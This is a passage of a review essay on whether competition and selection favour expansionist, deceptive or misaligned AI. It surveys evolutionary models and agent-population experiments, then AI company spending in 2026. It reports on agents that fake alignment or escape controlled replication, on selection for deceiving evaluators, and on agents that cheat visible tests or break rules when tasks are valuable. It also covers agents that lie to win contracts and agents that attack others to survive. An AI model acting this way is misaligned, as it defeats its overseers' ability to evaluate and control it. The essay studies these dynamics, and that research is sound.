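A lineage can also protect itself by diverting resources into backup servers or automatic repair. Selection then favours alignment or backups, depending on which provides more recovery for the same sacrifice. As backup technology improves, the aligned share drops abruptly to zero once backups do better on this measure. This is the part of the model closest to selection for expansion, because the lineage gathers capacity that its present work doesn't need. Like the cautious firms in Dutta and Radner's model, it does so to survive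 bad luck, and the reserves needn't leave anyone else worse off.

People also have a free-rider problem, because checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort and the benefits may go to everyone. If careful people direct their help with 95% accuracy and the rest help at random, at least 79% of people would have to be careful to reach the 85.5% threshold.

Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as a trait that people inherit, and show that selection eliminates it if careful people bear the whole burden of being careful while everyone shares the benefits. This is one of the less convincing parts of the model, because governments can pay inspectors out of taxes and change their policies much faster than human populations evolve. Carefulness does create a free-rider problem, but people have solved many similar ones.

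### Penalties and what follows them

As long as people control which AI systems get copied, they can penalise self-directed ones by giving them less computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited types under this penalty. One is openly self-directed, one complies by serving people, one only appears aligned, and one escapes by replicating outside the channels people control.

In the example, service reduces the number of successors a system leaves by 10%, appearing aligned reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of self-directed and compliant systems. The table shows how many successors each type leaves, compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

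| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears aligned | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below 12%, self-directed systems do better. Above 56%, evaluators' mistakes do too much harm to compliant systems, which are sometimes penalized themselves, whereas systems that imitate compliance well enough never are.

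Harsh penalties cause trouble here because evaluators sometimes impose them on compliant systems by mistake. If evaluators cut their error rate from 10% to 5%, compliance beats both pretence and escape even when the penalty is total. But if pretending takes less effort than serving people, no penalty can make compliance win. Better evaluation can help in that case, provided it makes pretending harder.

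Alignment that people establish this way may not last after controls end. Suppose people then help all AI systems equally, and serving people leaves aligned systems with 5% fewer copies per generation. The ratio of aligned to self-directed instances then falls by about 5% each generation. After 50 generations, or roughly one human generation if each AI generation takes six months, the ratio is about 8% of its starting value.

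Most AI systems may still not be self-directed by then. If one instance in a thousand was self-directed when controls ended, self-directed instances would take about 135 generations to make up half the population. If there were none, selection could not increase their share until retraining or some other change produced one.

Lo and Zhao also simulated three cases in which people kept directing some help to aligned systems. The aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations, but its long-run values were between 20% and 48%. Good behaviour soon after controls end is therefore weak evidence about what selection will eventually favour.

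### Performance against rules of conduct

A lineage may also have to hedge between doing what its users ask and following rules. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an AI agent whose copies must either complete a task or obey a rule that forbids it. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. Copies that choose wrongly leave no successors.

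As in the model of shared risk in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if it splits its copies in proportion to how often each choice succeeds. Here the best split is for 80% to complete the task and 20% to obey the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always completed the task. Selection therefore matches behaviour to what the environment rewards, whether or not that behaviour should be rewarded. If the rule limits purchases of computing power, and 80% of the time customers reward agents for ignoring it, most of the successful lineage's copies will ignore it.

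Developers often train agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an automatic scorer may check only whether the agent completed the task. Selection then favours agents that always complete the task, even if they break rules to do so. Brennan and colleagues predict that such agents will die out when they move to an environment that also rewards good conduct. This prediction depends on the severe assumption that an agent leaves no successors after one wrong choice. A company that loses a few customers over an agent's misconduct will probably keep running it.

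If an agent gives fixed weights to its task and to a rule, and is more likely to choose whichever scores higher, it will break almost any rule when the task is valuable enough. Such an agent might respect its computing budget on small jobs and exceed it on large ones, so tests with small jobs would miss the problem.

An agent could instead learn from experience how often people reward each choice in each situation. This keeps a valuable task from outweighing the rule, but later training can undo what the agent learned. Suppose an agent starts undecided and then sees people reward obedience 100 times in one situation. It would take 100 sandbox rewards for breaking the rule before the agent broke it at least half the time, but the first violation would probably come within 12 of those rewards. If the agent had seen obedience rewarded 1,000 times, it would take 1,000 sandbox rewards to reach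 the halfway point, and the first violation would probably come within 37. More obedience training therefore delays the first violation much less than it delays the point at which the agent breaks the rule half the time.

An agent that forgets old lessons is much easier to corrupt. If each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment just rewarded, seven sandbox rewards are enough to reverse any amount of earlier training. Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks. Those that kept training on their whole history broke the rule about 12% of the time after 21 sandbox exposures per situation, while comparable networks that trained only on the newest data broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four. These figures don't carry over to large language models because the networks are so small, but they illustrate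 how quickly restraint can be lost in transmission from one generation to the next.

A developer could also make the rule absolute. In the basic model, an absolute rule is dangerous if it is wrong, because a lineage that never breaks it dies out the first time the environment rewards breaking it. Under milder selection, where agents that refuse a rewarded task still leave some successors, always obeying the rule can be the best policy even if people occasionally reward disobedience. A ban on acquiring computing power without permission probably fits the milder case, since an agent that asks first will lose some business but rarely all of it.

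### Systems that design their successors

When AI systems design their own successors, a system that does well itself may still have descendants that do poorly. Harris measures a lineage's prospects by its "lineage exponent", the long-run average factor by which it grows each generation. Suppose system A earns enough computing power to grow by half in its first generation, but designs successors that only replace themselves. System B and its successors grow by 10% every generation. If they start equal, B's lineage overtakes A's in the fifth generation, and the gap keeps growing.

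Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value any design can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy only produces copies of itself, so it preserves a good design when later ones turn out worse. AI companies do something similar when they keep old models they can return to.

In Harris's model, people allocate computing power to AI systems and may reward a system for deceiving them. If deception increases the computing power a system receives, and systems pass on deception and capability independently, the population eventually reaches the maximum of both. This holds however small the reward, although a small reward might take an extremely long time to have much effect.

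The proof also works if the extra trait is something other than deception. If people gave more computing power to systems that acquired more, and acquisitiveness didn't interfere with capability, acquisitiveness would reach its maximum too. But if acquisitive systems were worse at their work or lost customers, capability and acquisitiveness might not both be able to reach their maximum.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators. Objective tests could still select for expansion. Revenue, for example, is fairly objective, and a system might increase it by taking over more and more of its customers' work.

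*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a more concrete reason to worry about testing. In most of its simulations, populations ended up with deceptive models that scored well on tests but had little real value.

No single change to the tests stopped deception from taking over without greatly reducing the models' performance. Only combining more capable evaluators with tests that adapted to the models reduced deception while improving both performance and real value.

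### Races between developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model, which concerns developers rather than their AI systems. In it, teams race to be first to a dominant AI technology. Safety precautions slow a team down, but a team that skips them may lose everything in an accident.

Suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, and the prize is large and can be won soon. If the chance of an accident is above 33% (1 − 1/1.5), teams gain more on average when all of them are careful. But a careless team always beats a careful one to the prize unless it has an accident, so carefulness spreads only if the chance is above 78% (1 − 1/4.5). Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though every team would gain if all of them were careful, so regulation would help the developers themselves.

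When the chance of an accident is below 33%, the teams gain more on average from a careless race, so they have little reason to want regulation. The public might still want it, because an accident can hurt people who have no share in the prize.

In Han and colleagues' model, strategies spread because teams copy more successful rivals, so it describes imitation more than the replacement of losing teams. The model also selects for speed, and a fast, careless team needn't want more resources than its project requires. It supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can erode safety, but it doesn't address whether the resulting AI systems would be expansionist.

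### How well the assumptions fit today's AI

Lo and Zhao's model distinguishes AI systems by how much of their resources they give away, so "self-directed" in the model doesn't mean the same as expansionist. An aligned instance that gives up 10% of its resources puts the other 90% into replication. If a self-directed lineage grows by 50% in a normal generation, a wholly aligned one grows by 35%, so both kinds may expand rapidly. A self-directed instance could be an ordinary product whose developer reinvests all the revenue.

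The harm to people is also an assumption. Lo and Zhao suppose that aligned activity speeds up human population growth, that self-directed activity slows it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence can grow without limit, people need at least half of AI activity to be aligned. In the earlier example, insurance supports an aligned share of at most 20%, so people would eventually die out if the AI population could outgrow them without their help. But the model includes no mechanism by which replication would harm people, and a system that runs on spare computing power might not harm them.

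Hendrycks adds that pursuing individual power to an extreme can reduce fitness. In Lo and Zhao's model, self-directed systems never provoke rivals or regulators by growing, except where people impose a penalty, so the model may overstate the advantage of unlimited replication.

AI systems today also mostly do not replicate on their own. Companies and their customers still decide which systems get copied, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. The results about penalties and about people allocating computing power therefore apply better now than the results about AI populations that outgrow humanity.

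When companies provide the human help, each restores its own model after an outage because that model makes money, whether or not it serves the public. The accuracy of help might therefore be close to 50% for services that benefit people in general, and at 50% the insurance is worthless. Customers' payments could still reward services that benefit those customers.

Researchers could measure some of the quantities in these models:

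- To estimate the cost of alignment, a company could compare the earnings of similar agents with and without a particular restriction.
- Auditors could mix agents whose behaviour they already know into a test and count how often evaluators misjudge them.
- Engineers could shut down an isolated group of agents and measure how much of it recovers without human help.

The probability of a shock is much harder to estimate. Suppose researchers followed 10 lineages for five years, with two generations a year, and saw no failure that would have destroyed a lineage without outside help. Even after those 100 generations without a shock, the true probability per generation could be 0.1% or as high as 3%. With a 10% cost of service, perfectly directed help and no self-repair, selection would favour an aligned share of 1% at the lower probability and 30% at the higher one.

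Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of assumed values. With no self-repair and no rewards in normal times, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal resources raised the figure to 36%. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they aren't probabilities of human survival, but they suggest that rewarding good behaviour in normal times matters far more than rescuing well-behaved systems after a disaster.

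Brennan and colleagues propose a test that needs no estimate of rare disasters. An evaluator raises the value of a task while holding fixed a rule and the harm from breaking it, and records how often the agent breaks the rule. If the rule were a limit on computing power, the test would measure whether an agent becomes more expansionist as the task becomes more valuable.

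## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Models like Lo and Zhao's assume that AI agents pass on their traits and that competition selects among agents based on those traits. Researchers have begun to check this by running populations of agents and recording which behaviours become common. Their experiments show that selection can change agents' behaviour within a few dozen rounds, sometimes in a direction nobody rewarded. None of the main experiments measured whether agents pass on a tendency to acquire resources to their successors, so they provide only indirect evidence about expansion.

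An early example is Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray described starting it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Occasional copying errors produced variation, and when the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old or faulty ones.

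A one-bit change to the original program produced a parasite of 45 instructions, which relied on its neighbours' copying code. Ray (1996) estimated that parasites copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts. Later programs exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran their code, they captured its processor and used it to copy themselves, eventually driving the parasites extinct. Nobody designed the programs to seize a rival's resources, but the rule for sharing out processor time decided whether bigger programs did better. Selection favoured small programs, which had less to copy, when every program got an equal turn, and large ones when a program's turn grew faster than its size.

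### A market that removes bankrupt agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up something similar with modern AI agents. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem a round for 25 rounds. Each problem required multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work.

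Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines for mistakes, but paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The new agent's prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Another copy of Claude did the rewriting. Its instructions were to vary the prompt, with no mention of what the market rewarded.

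The agents had no memory and received no feedback. They didn't know the payment rule or even that they could go bankrupt, so planning can't explain what happened. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition. A founding lineage is one of the original 20 agents and all its descendants.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Share of the largest lineage |
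|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. With fines, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. A typical agent in the first round lost about 215 units a round and would have gone bankrupt within five rounds, while an agent with 94% accuracy gained 70 a round. When tokens cost money, the population never became profitable, and the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end. These agents went bankrupt more slowly than the ones they had replaced, which fits Alchian's point that firms only have to do better than their actual competitors.

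The condition without payments is a neutral control, which shows what happens when agents are copied and changed without selection. The control is needed because the model that rewrites the prompts has biases. If it tends to add advice about working carefully, accuracy could rise even if the market had no effect. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral runs. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this rise could be due to chance, but it is too large to ignore, at about half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines.

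That comparison probably overstates the effect of rewriting in the market with fines, because the neutral prompts were rewritten far more often. Two agents were replaced in each neutral round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the market with fines. In the market that charged for tokens, turnover was almost the same as in the neutral runs, and accuracy fell to 10% even though rewriting seemed to push it up. The collapse in accuracy is therefore the clearest evidence of selection.

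### Traits that nobody priced

Across the 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as high in each market and in the neutral runs, so it comes from the model, which does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps. Charging for tokens favoured prompts like "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy, as a correlated trait, fell along with the agents' word count. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so nothing in the market selected against the decline.

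Expansion could spread the same way. Suppose operators copy the agents that bring in the most revenue, regardless of how much computing power each one gathers. If revenue and the tendency to gather computing power have an inherited correlation of 0.2, copying the top tenth of agents by revenue would raise that tendency by about 0.35 standard deviations in one round. A correlation of −0.2 would lower it by the same amount.

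Only an inherited correlation has this effect. An agent might earn high revenue and gather a lot of computing power because a rich customer gave it a large job, but its successors wouldn't be any more acquisitive as a result. None of the experiments described here measured the inherited correlation between acquisitiveness and revenue or established whether it is positive.

The experiment includes one small case of resource use, because tokens use computing power. When tokens were free, agents came to use 42% more of them, but use also rose in the neutral runs, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The agents also needed many of those tokens to get the right answer, so using them wasn't expansionist. When tokens cost money, use nearly halved, so charging for a resource can evidently select very strongly against using it.

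Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately kept the experiment simple. They used one model and one type of problem, and the agents never traded or communicated. The market that charged for tokens also penalized errors unusually lightly. Most customers would stop paying for a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten, though those who can't check the answers might keep paying. The experiment is meant to inform Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues, but each side could cite it as support, because people set the payment rule, as breeders would, but nobody wanted the agents that resulted.

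### Selection for wealth that favoured generosity

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) also removed the poorest agents, but their agents knew the rules. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent could give away some of its units, and the other received double that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how generous their partner had recently been to others. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models that are now old.

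An agent keeps the most in any one round by giving nothing. Even so, under a rule that preserved the richest agents, those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average and also much richer, partly because they gave less to partners who had been stingy. In the best Claude run, the average donation rose by 4.35% a generation. Donations declined among GPT-4o agents, falling by an average of 1.65% a generation even in their best run.

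Here the experimenters selected directly for holding resources, and in some populations the generous agents ended up with the most. Keeping resources for oneself can be a poor way to accumulate them if others notice and respond. But the outcome was fragile, and cooperation failed in two of the five Claude runs. The first generation in those runs donated 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded.

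The models also differed when agents could punish a partner by giving up some of their own units to remove twice as many of the partner's. Claude agents punished partners in 0.06% of encounters, and their average wealth was higher than without the option. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did so in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral control, and they acknowledge that a bias in how new agents write their strategies could explain part of the result. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In terms of the Price equation, transmission rather than selection may explain some of the difference between the models.

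### Training and self-revision

Competition can also change agents without removing any of them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model played twenty simulated members of the public, who chose between the messages, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the message that most of the twenty preferred.

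The trained models generally won more often against their earlier versions. When real people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, they preferred the new ones 520 times out of 925. Harmful content, such as false claims and populist attacks, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

The headline percentages make these increases look larger than they were. The 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training method. For elections, El and Zou report a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen. In one case, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its win rate barely changed,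 so the extra misrepresentation can't have won many customers.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents revise their own instructions instead. Agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, and a client agent that could not check their claims picked the winner. Each agent then reflected on what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. The table gives averages across the six models when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

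| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

Most agents were deceptive from the start, so self-revision mainly made them deceive and win more often. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, a biological term for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone follows it. A single revision can't establish that, because testing it would require putting a few honest agents into a deceptive population and following them over many generations.

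When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, although about 40% of its turns still contained something deceptive. However, deceptive strategies transferred better to unfamiliar scenarios. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract with a strategy developed for deception and 67% with one developed for honesty.

Both experiments support the concern that rewarding competitive success can encourage dishonesty. But they provide little evidence about expansion, because a bidder that lies to win a contract may have no aim beyond winning it.

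### Copying from teammates

Agents can also learn a behaviour from each other while they work. Vaid's finding that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted comes from a series of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In the rest of the series, the cheating started easily and was hard to stop.

In teams whose shared record was still empty, a third of agents cheated in the first round. The cause seems to have been a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

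Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when Vaid used a different programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Cheating also varied by model. When one accepted cheat was visible, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials.

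Acquisitive behavior might spread in the same way. If agents saw in a shared log that a teammate had taken extra computing time and finished its job, they might start taking extra too. The whole team could become acquisitive within a few rounds, and it might stop just as quickly once the example disappeared from the log. If teammates copy each other until they all behave alike, selecting the best agent within a team makes little difference, but an operator could still select between teams.

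### Survival in a world with limited energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a grid world where they had to find energy and died if they ran out. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and producing offspring used 150. Agents could also give energy to others, or kill them and take theirs. The instructions described the world and the available actions but didn't set a goal.

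When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being instructed to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but some built up larger reserves first. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1-mini agents largely stopped moving once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This difference is relevant to the study of expansion, although an agent can explore without acquiring more resources.

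Some trials paired agents that had 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of these trials and two Gemini models in 50%, but the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition.

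Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. Three models complied every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed lethal poison. Three other models complied every time in both cases.

*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of misaligned values in communities of AI agents, distinguishes power-seeking from self-preservation. It classes an action as power-seeking if the main aim is to gain control, influence or resources beyond what short-term survival requires, and as self-preservation if the aim is to avoid something like starvation. By this standard, the starving GPT-4o agents were preserving themselves. Attacks by agents that already had plenty of energy would be much better evidence of an expansionist disposition.

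*OpenLife* (2026) extended the idea beyond simulation by deploying six agents in the open world. Each call to the underlying model used up part of an agent's budget, and running out counted as death. The agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy. People set up accounts for them, repaired failures and made some of the changes they asked for, so an agent's survival depended partly on human help. With only six agents, there was also little variation for selection to act on.

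### What the agents inherited

Competition or scarcity changed behaviour in most of these studies, but the changes came about in different ways.

| Study | How behaviour could change | What passed to later agents or versions | Main behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Selection among agents | Rewritten prompts | Accuracy and token use |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Selection among agents, and learning from survivors | Advice on strategy | Donations |
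| El and Zou | Training | Model weights | Persuasion and harmful content |
| Ying and colleagues | Self-revision | An agent's own revised instructions | Deception |
| Vaid | Imitation | Mostly examples in a shared record | Cheating |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Response to scarcity | The same model and starting prompt | Attacks, sharing and reproduction |

Only the first two studies removed unsuccessful agents and passed on traits from the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes came closest to measuring acquisition as an inherited trait, because an agent that donates less keeps more. But they didn't define how much an agent needed, so an agent that held on to its units may have been acquisitive or just cautious.

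*TerraLingua* (2026) is a promising platform for a more direct test. Its agents live in a grid world with limited energy and lifespans, have stable personality traits, and can reproduce. The main findings concern cooperation, division of labour and shared culture, but the code is public, so other researchers could adapt it to study acquisition.

### A direct test

Researchers could test whether competition selects for acquiring resources by extending the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built. Each job would need a known amount of computing credit, say 100 units, and agents could take more from a shared pool. An agent's acquisition score would be the amount it took beyond 100 units and a small reserve for mistakes. The founding prompts would differ in how readily they led agents to take extra. Agents couldn't plan for the market or imitate each other, because they wouldn't know the payment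 rule or see each other's work.

Before starting the market, researchers would need to check that acquisitiveness is heritable. They could rewrite each founding prompt many times and compare the scores of parents and offspring. If two parents differ by 10 units and their offspring differ by 6 on average, about 60% of the difference is inherited. If the offspring hardly differ, selection would hardly make later generations more acquisitive, however well the acquisitive agents do.

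Rewriting can also shift every prompt in the same direction. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), which examines ways of merging two agents' prompts, separates this drift from real inheritance by comparing each merged prompt with a "zero-dose" version, in effect one rewritten without the other agent's contribution. It also measures progress against a fixed panel of opponents. In a test of acquisition, researchers could similarly rewrite prompts that don't mention resources, and score every generation on the same jobs outside the market. They should give agents plenty of credit during these jobs, so that the score reflects acquisition beyond what an agent needs to survive.

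The market itself would need at least four conditions.

| Condition | Effect of taking extra credit | What a rise in acquisition would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Raises earnings at no cost | Acquisition spreads when it pays |
| Priced | Raises earnings but has a cost | The gain exceeds the cost |
| Unpriced | Doesn't affect earnings | Acquisition is linked to another trait that pays |
| Neutral | No earnings, random replacement | Rewriting makes prompts more acquisitive |

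A rise in any of the first three conditions would support the table's interpretation only if it exceeded the rise in the neutral runs. For a fair comparison, each neutral run should replace the same number of agents in each round as went bankrupt in that round of a matching market run.

Researchers could vary the cost in the priced condition to find where selection changes direction. If 10 extra units of credit add 5 to an agent's average earnings, the change should come at a price of about 0.5 per unit. The costs could include penalties for taking credit that rivals needed, or business lost when customers discover what an agent has done and leave. Some of these costs should arrive late or unpredictably, since an agent that does well on average can still go bankrupt after a few bad rounds.

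The test would also have to be much larger than the original experiment. In a population of 20 that starts half acquisitive, replacing two agents at random each round for 25 rounds would typically move the acquisitive share up or down by about 24 percentage points by chance. Pilgrim and colleagues could detect selection because it was extremely strong. If acquisitive agents had a 5% advantage each time the whole population turned over, their share would rise from 50% to only 53% over the same 25 rounds.

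With 200 agents, 20 replacements a round and 400 rounds, the same advantage would raise the share to about 88%. Luck would typically move the share by about 29 points in a single neutral run, but it would move the average of ten runs by only about nine. Each run would require 80,000 answers, more than five times as many as the entire original experiment. A smaller study could still detect a large advantage, but failing to detect one wouldn't rule out a modest advantage.

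Researchers could then add a developer who periodically edits the prompts to make agents more restrained, and measure how often the developer must edit them to stop acquisition from rising. In further runs, they could tell agents the payment rule or let agents see each other's work. Comparing these runs with the original ones would show how much planning and imitation add to the effect of selection.

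## What has been observed among AI companies and deployed agents

In late 2026, investors are funding AI companies to grow much faster than their revenue would allow. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 the quarter before. In 2025, it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

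Anthropic, its closest rival, comes nearer to covering its costs. It lost more than $8 billion on operations in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Its adjusted figures, which exclude employees' share awards and some other items, show a profit of about 15% of revenue.

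Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its losses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's October prospectus lists computing contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount, so it has to pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. That equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The largest technology companies are spending even faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell 70% in a year to about $62 billion.

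These sums are enormous, but spending is expansionist only if it exceeds what a company needs. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and building for customers who are already waiting is ordinary business. Anthropic's contracts are harder to classify, because some of the capacity is probably for customers it doesn't have yet. But airlines also order aircraft years ahead, and few people would call that expansionist.

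### Selection, strategy or a boom

If selection were causing the growth, companies that expand less would be falling behind those that expand more. The two leading developers' 2026 revenues don't show this very clearly.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's revenue divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Second | 6.7 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 1.7 |

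Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so the changes in the last column are more informative than the levels. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's doubled in one quarter and did not rise in the next. OpenAI's growth had caught up because it released new models, cut prices aggressively and sold more agents. Economists have similarly found that one good period for an established firm does little to predict how it will perform in the next.

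OpenAI didn't have to shrink when it fell behind, either. In November it was completing a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had already raised the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That $11 billion is roughly one quarter's adjusted loss. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* put the company's funds at $73 billion. That would last about 20 months if its third-quarter loss were entirely cash, or almost five years at its first-quarter rate of cash use. The market may therefore take a long time to remove an AI company that spends too much.

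The growth in capital spending came from companies changing their own plans. In January, Fitzgerald's figures for 2026 spending by the four technology giants added up to at least $640 billion. By October the total was $720–740 billion. All four had raised their plans and none had gone out of business, so no bolder company had replaced a cautious one. In the Price equation, this growth is change within lineages, and the selection term contributes nothing to it.

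Strategy explains much of why AI companies accept heavy early losses, which can evidently be an investment. Anthropic lost billions in 2025, then made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's managers could reasonably hope for a similar turnaround.

AI companies have also changed course under pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort", but ChatGPT began showing adverts in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August the adverts were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September. If a company drops a restraint for such a small share of revenue, its other restraints may not be fixed either, and could disappear without selection removing them.

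Investment in AI is also booming. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial share sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the offer price but were 14% above it by mid-afternoon, so buyers disagreed about what the company was worth.

Some big spenders have lost market value, but investors seem to have been reacting to results more than to expansion as such. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value, about $500 billion, in a day after its October results, while Amazon fell by roughly 7% and Microsoft rose by about 4% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). All three were spending heavily on data centres, but Alphabet and Amazon had missed analysts' forecasts and Microsoft had beaten them.

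On balance, the figures seem to reflect company strategy funded by an investment boom, with very little selection so far. Selection could still come suddenly. If investors stopped funding losses, OpenAI would have to cut its spending quickly, but Anthropic would still owe money for capacity it might not need. The $122 billion in Anthropic's prospectus and the proceeds of its share sale would cover less than half of the contracts it can't cancel. A crash would remove companies that had committed to too much spending, and those might well be the most expansionist ones.

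### Attempts to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Their appeal to the government suggests that they doubted their own companies could slow down alone.

Four months later, Anthropic did slow down alone. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American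 companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

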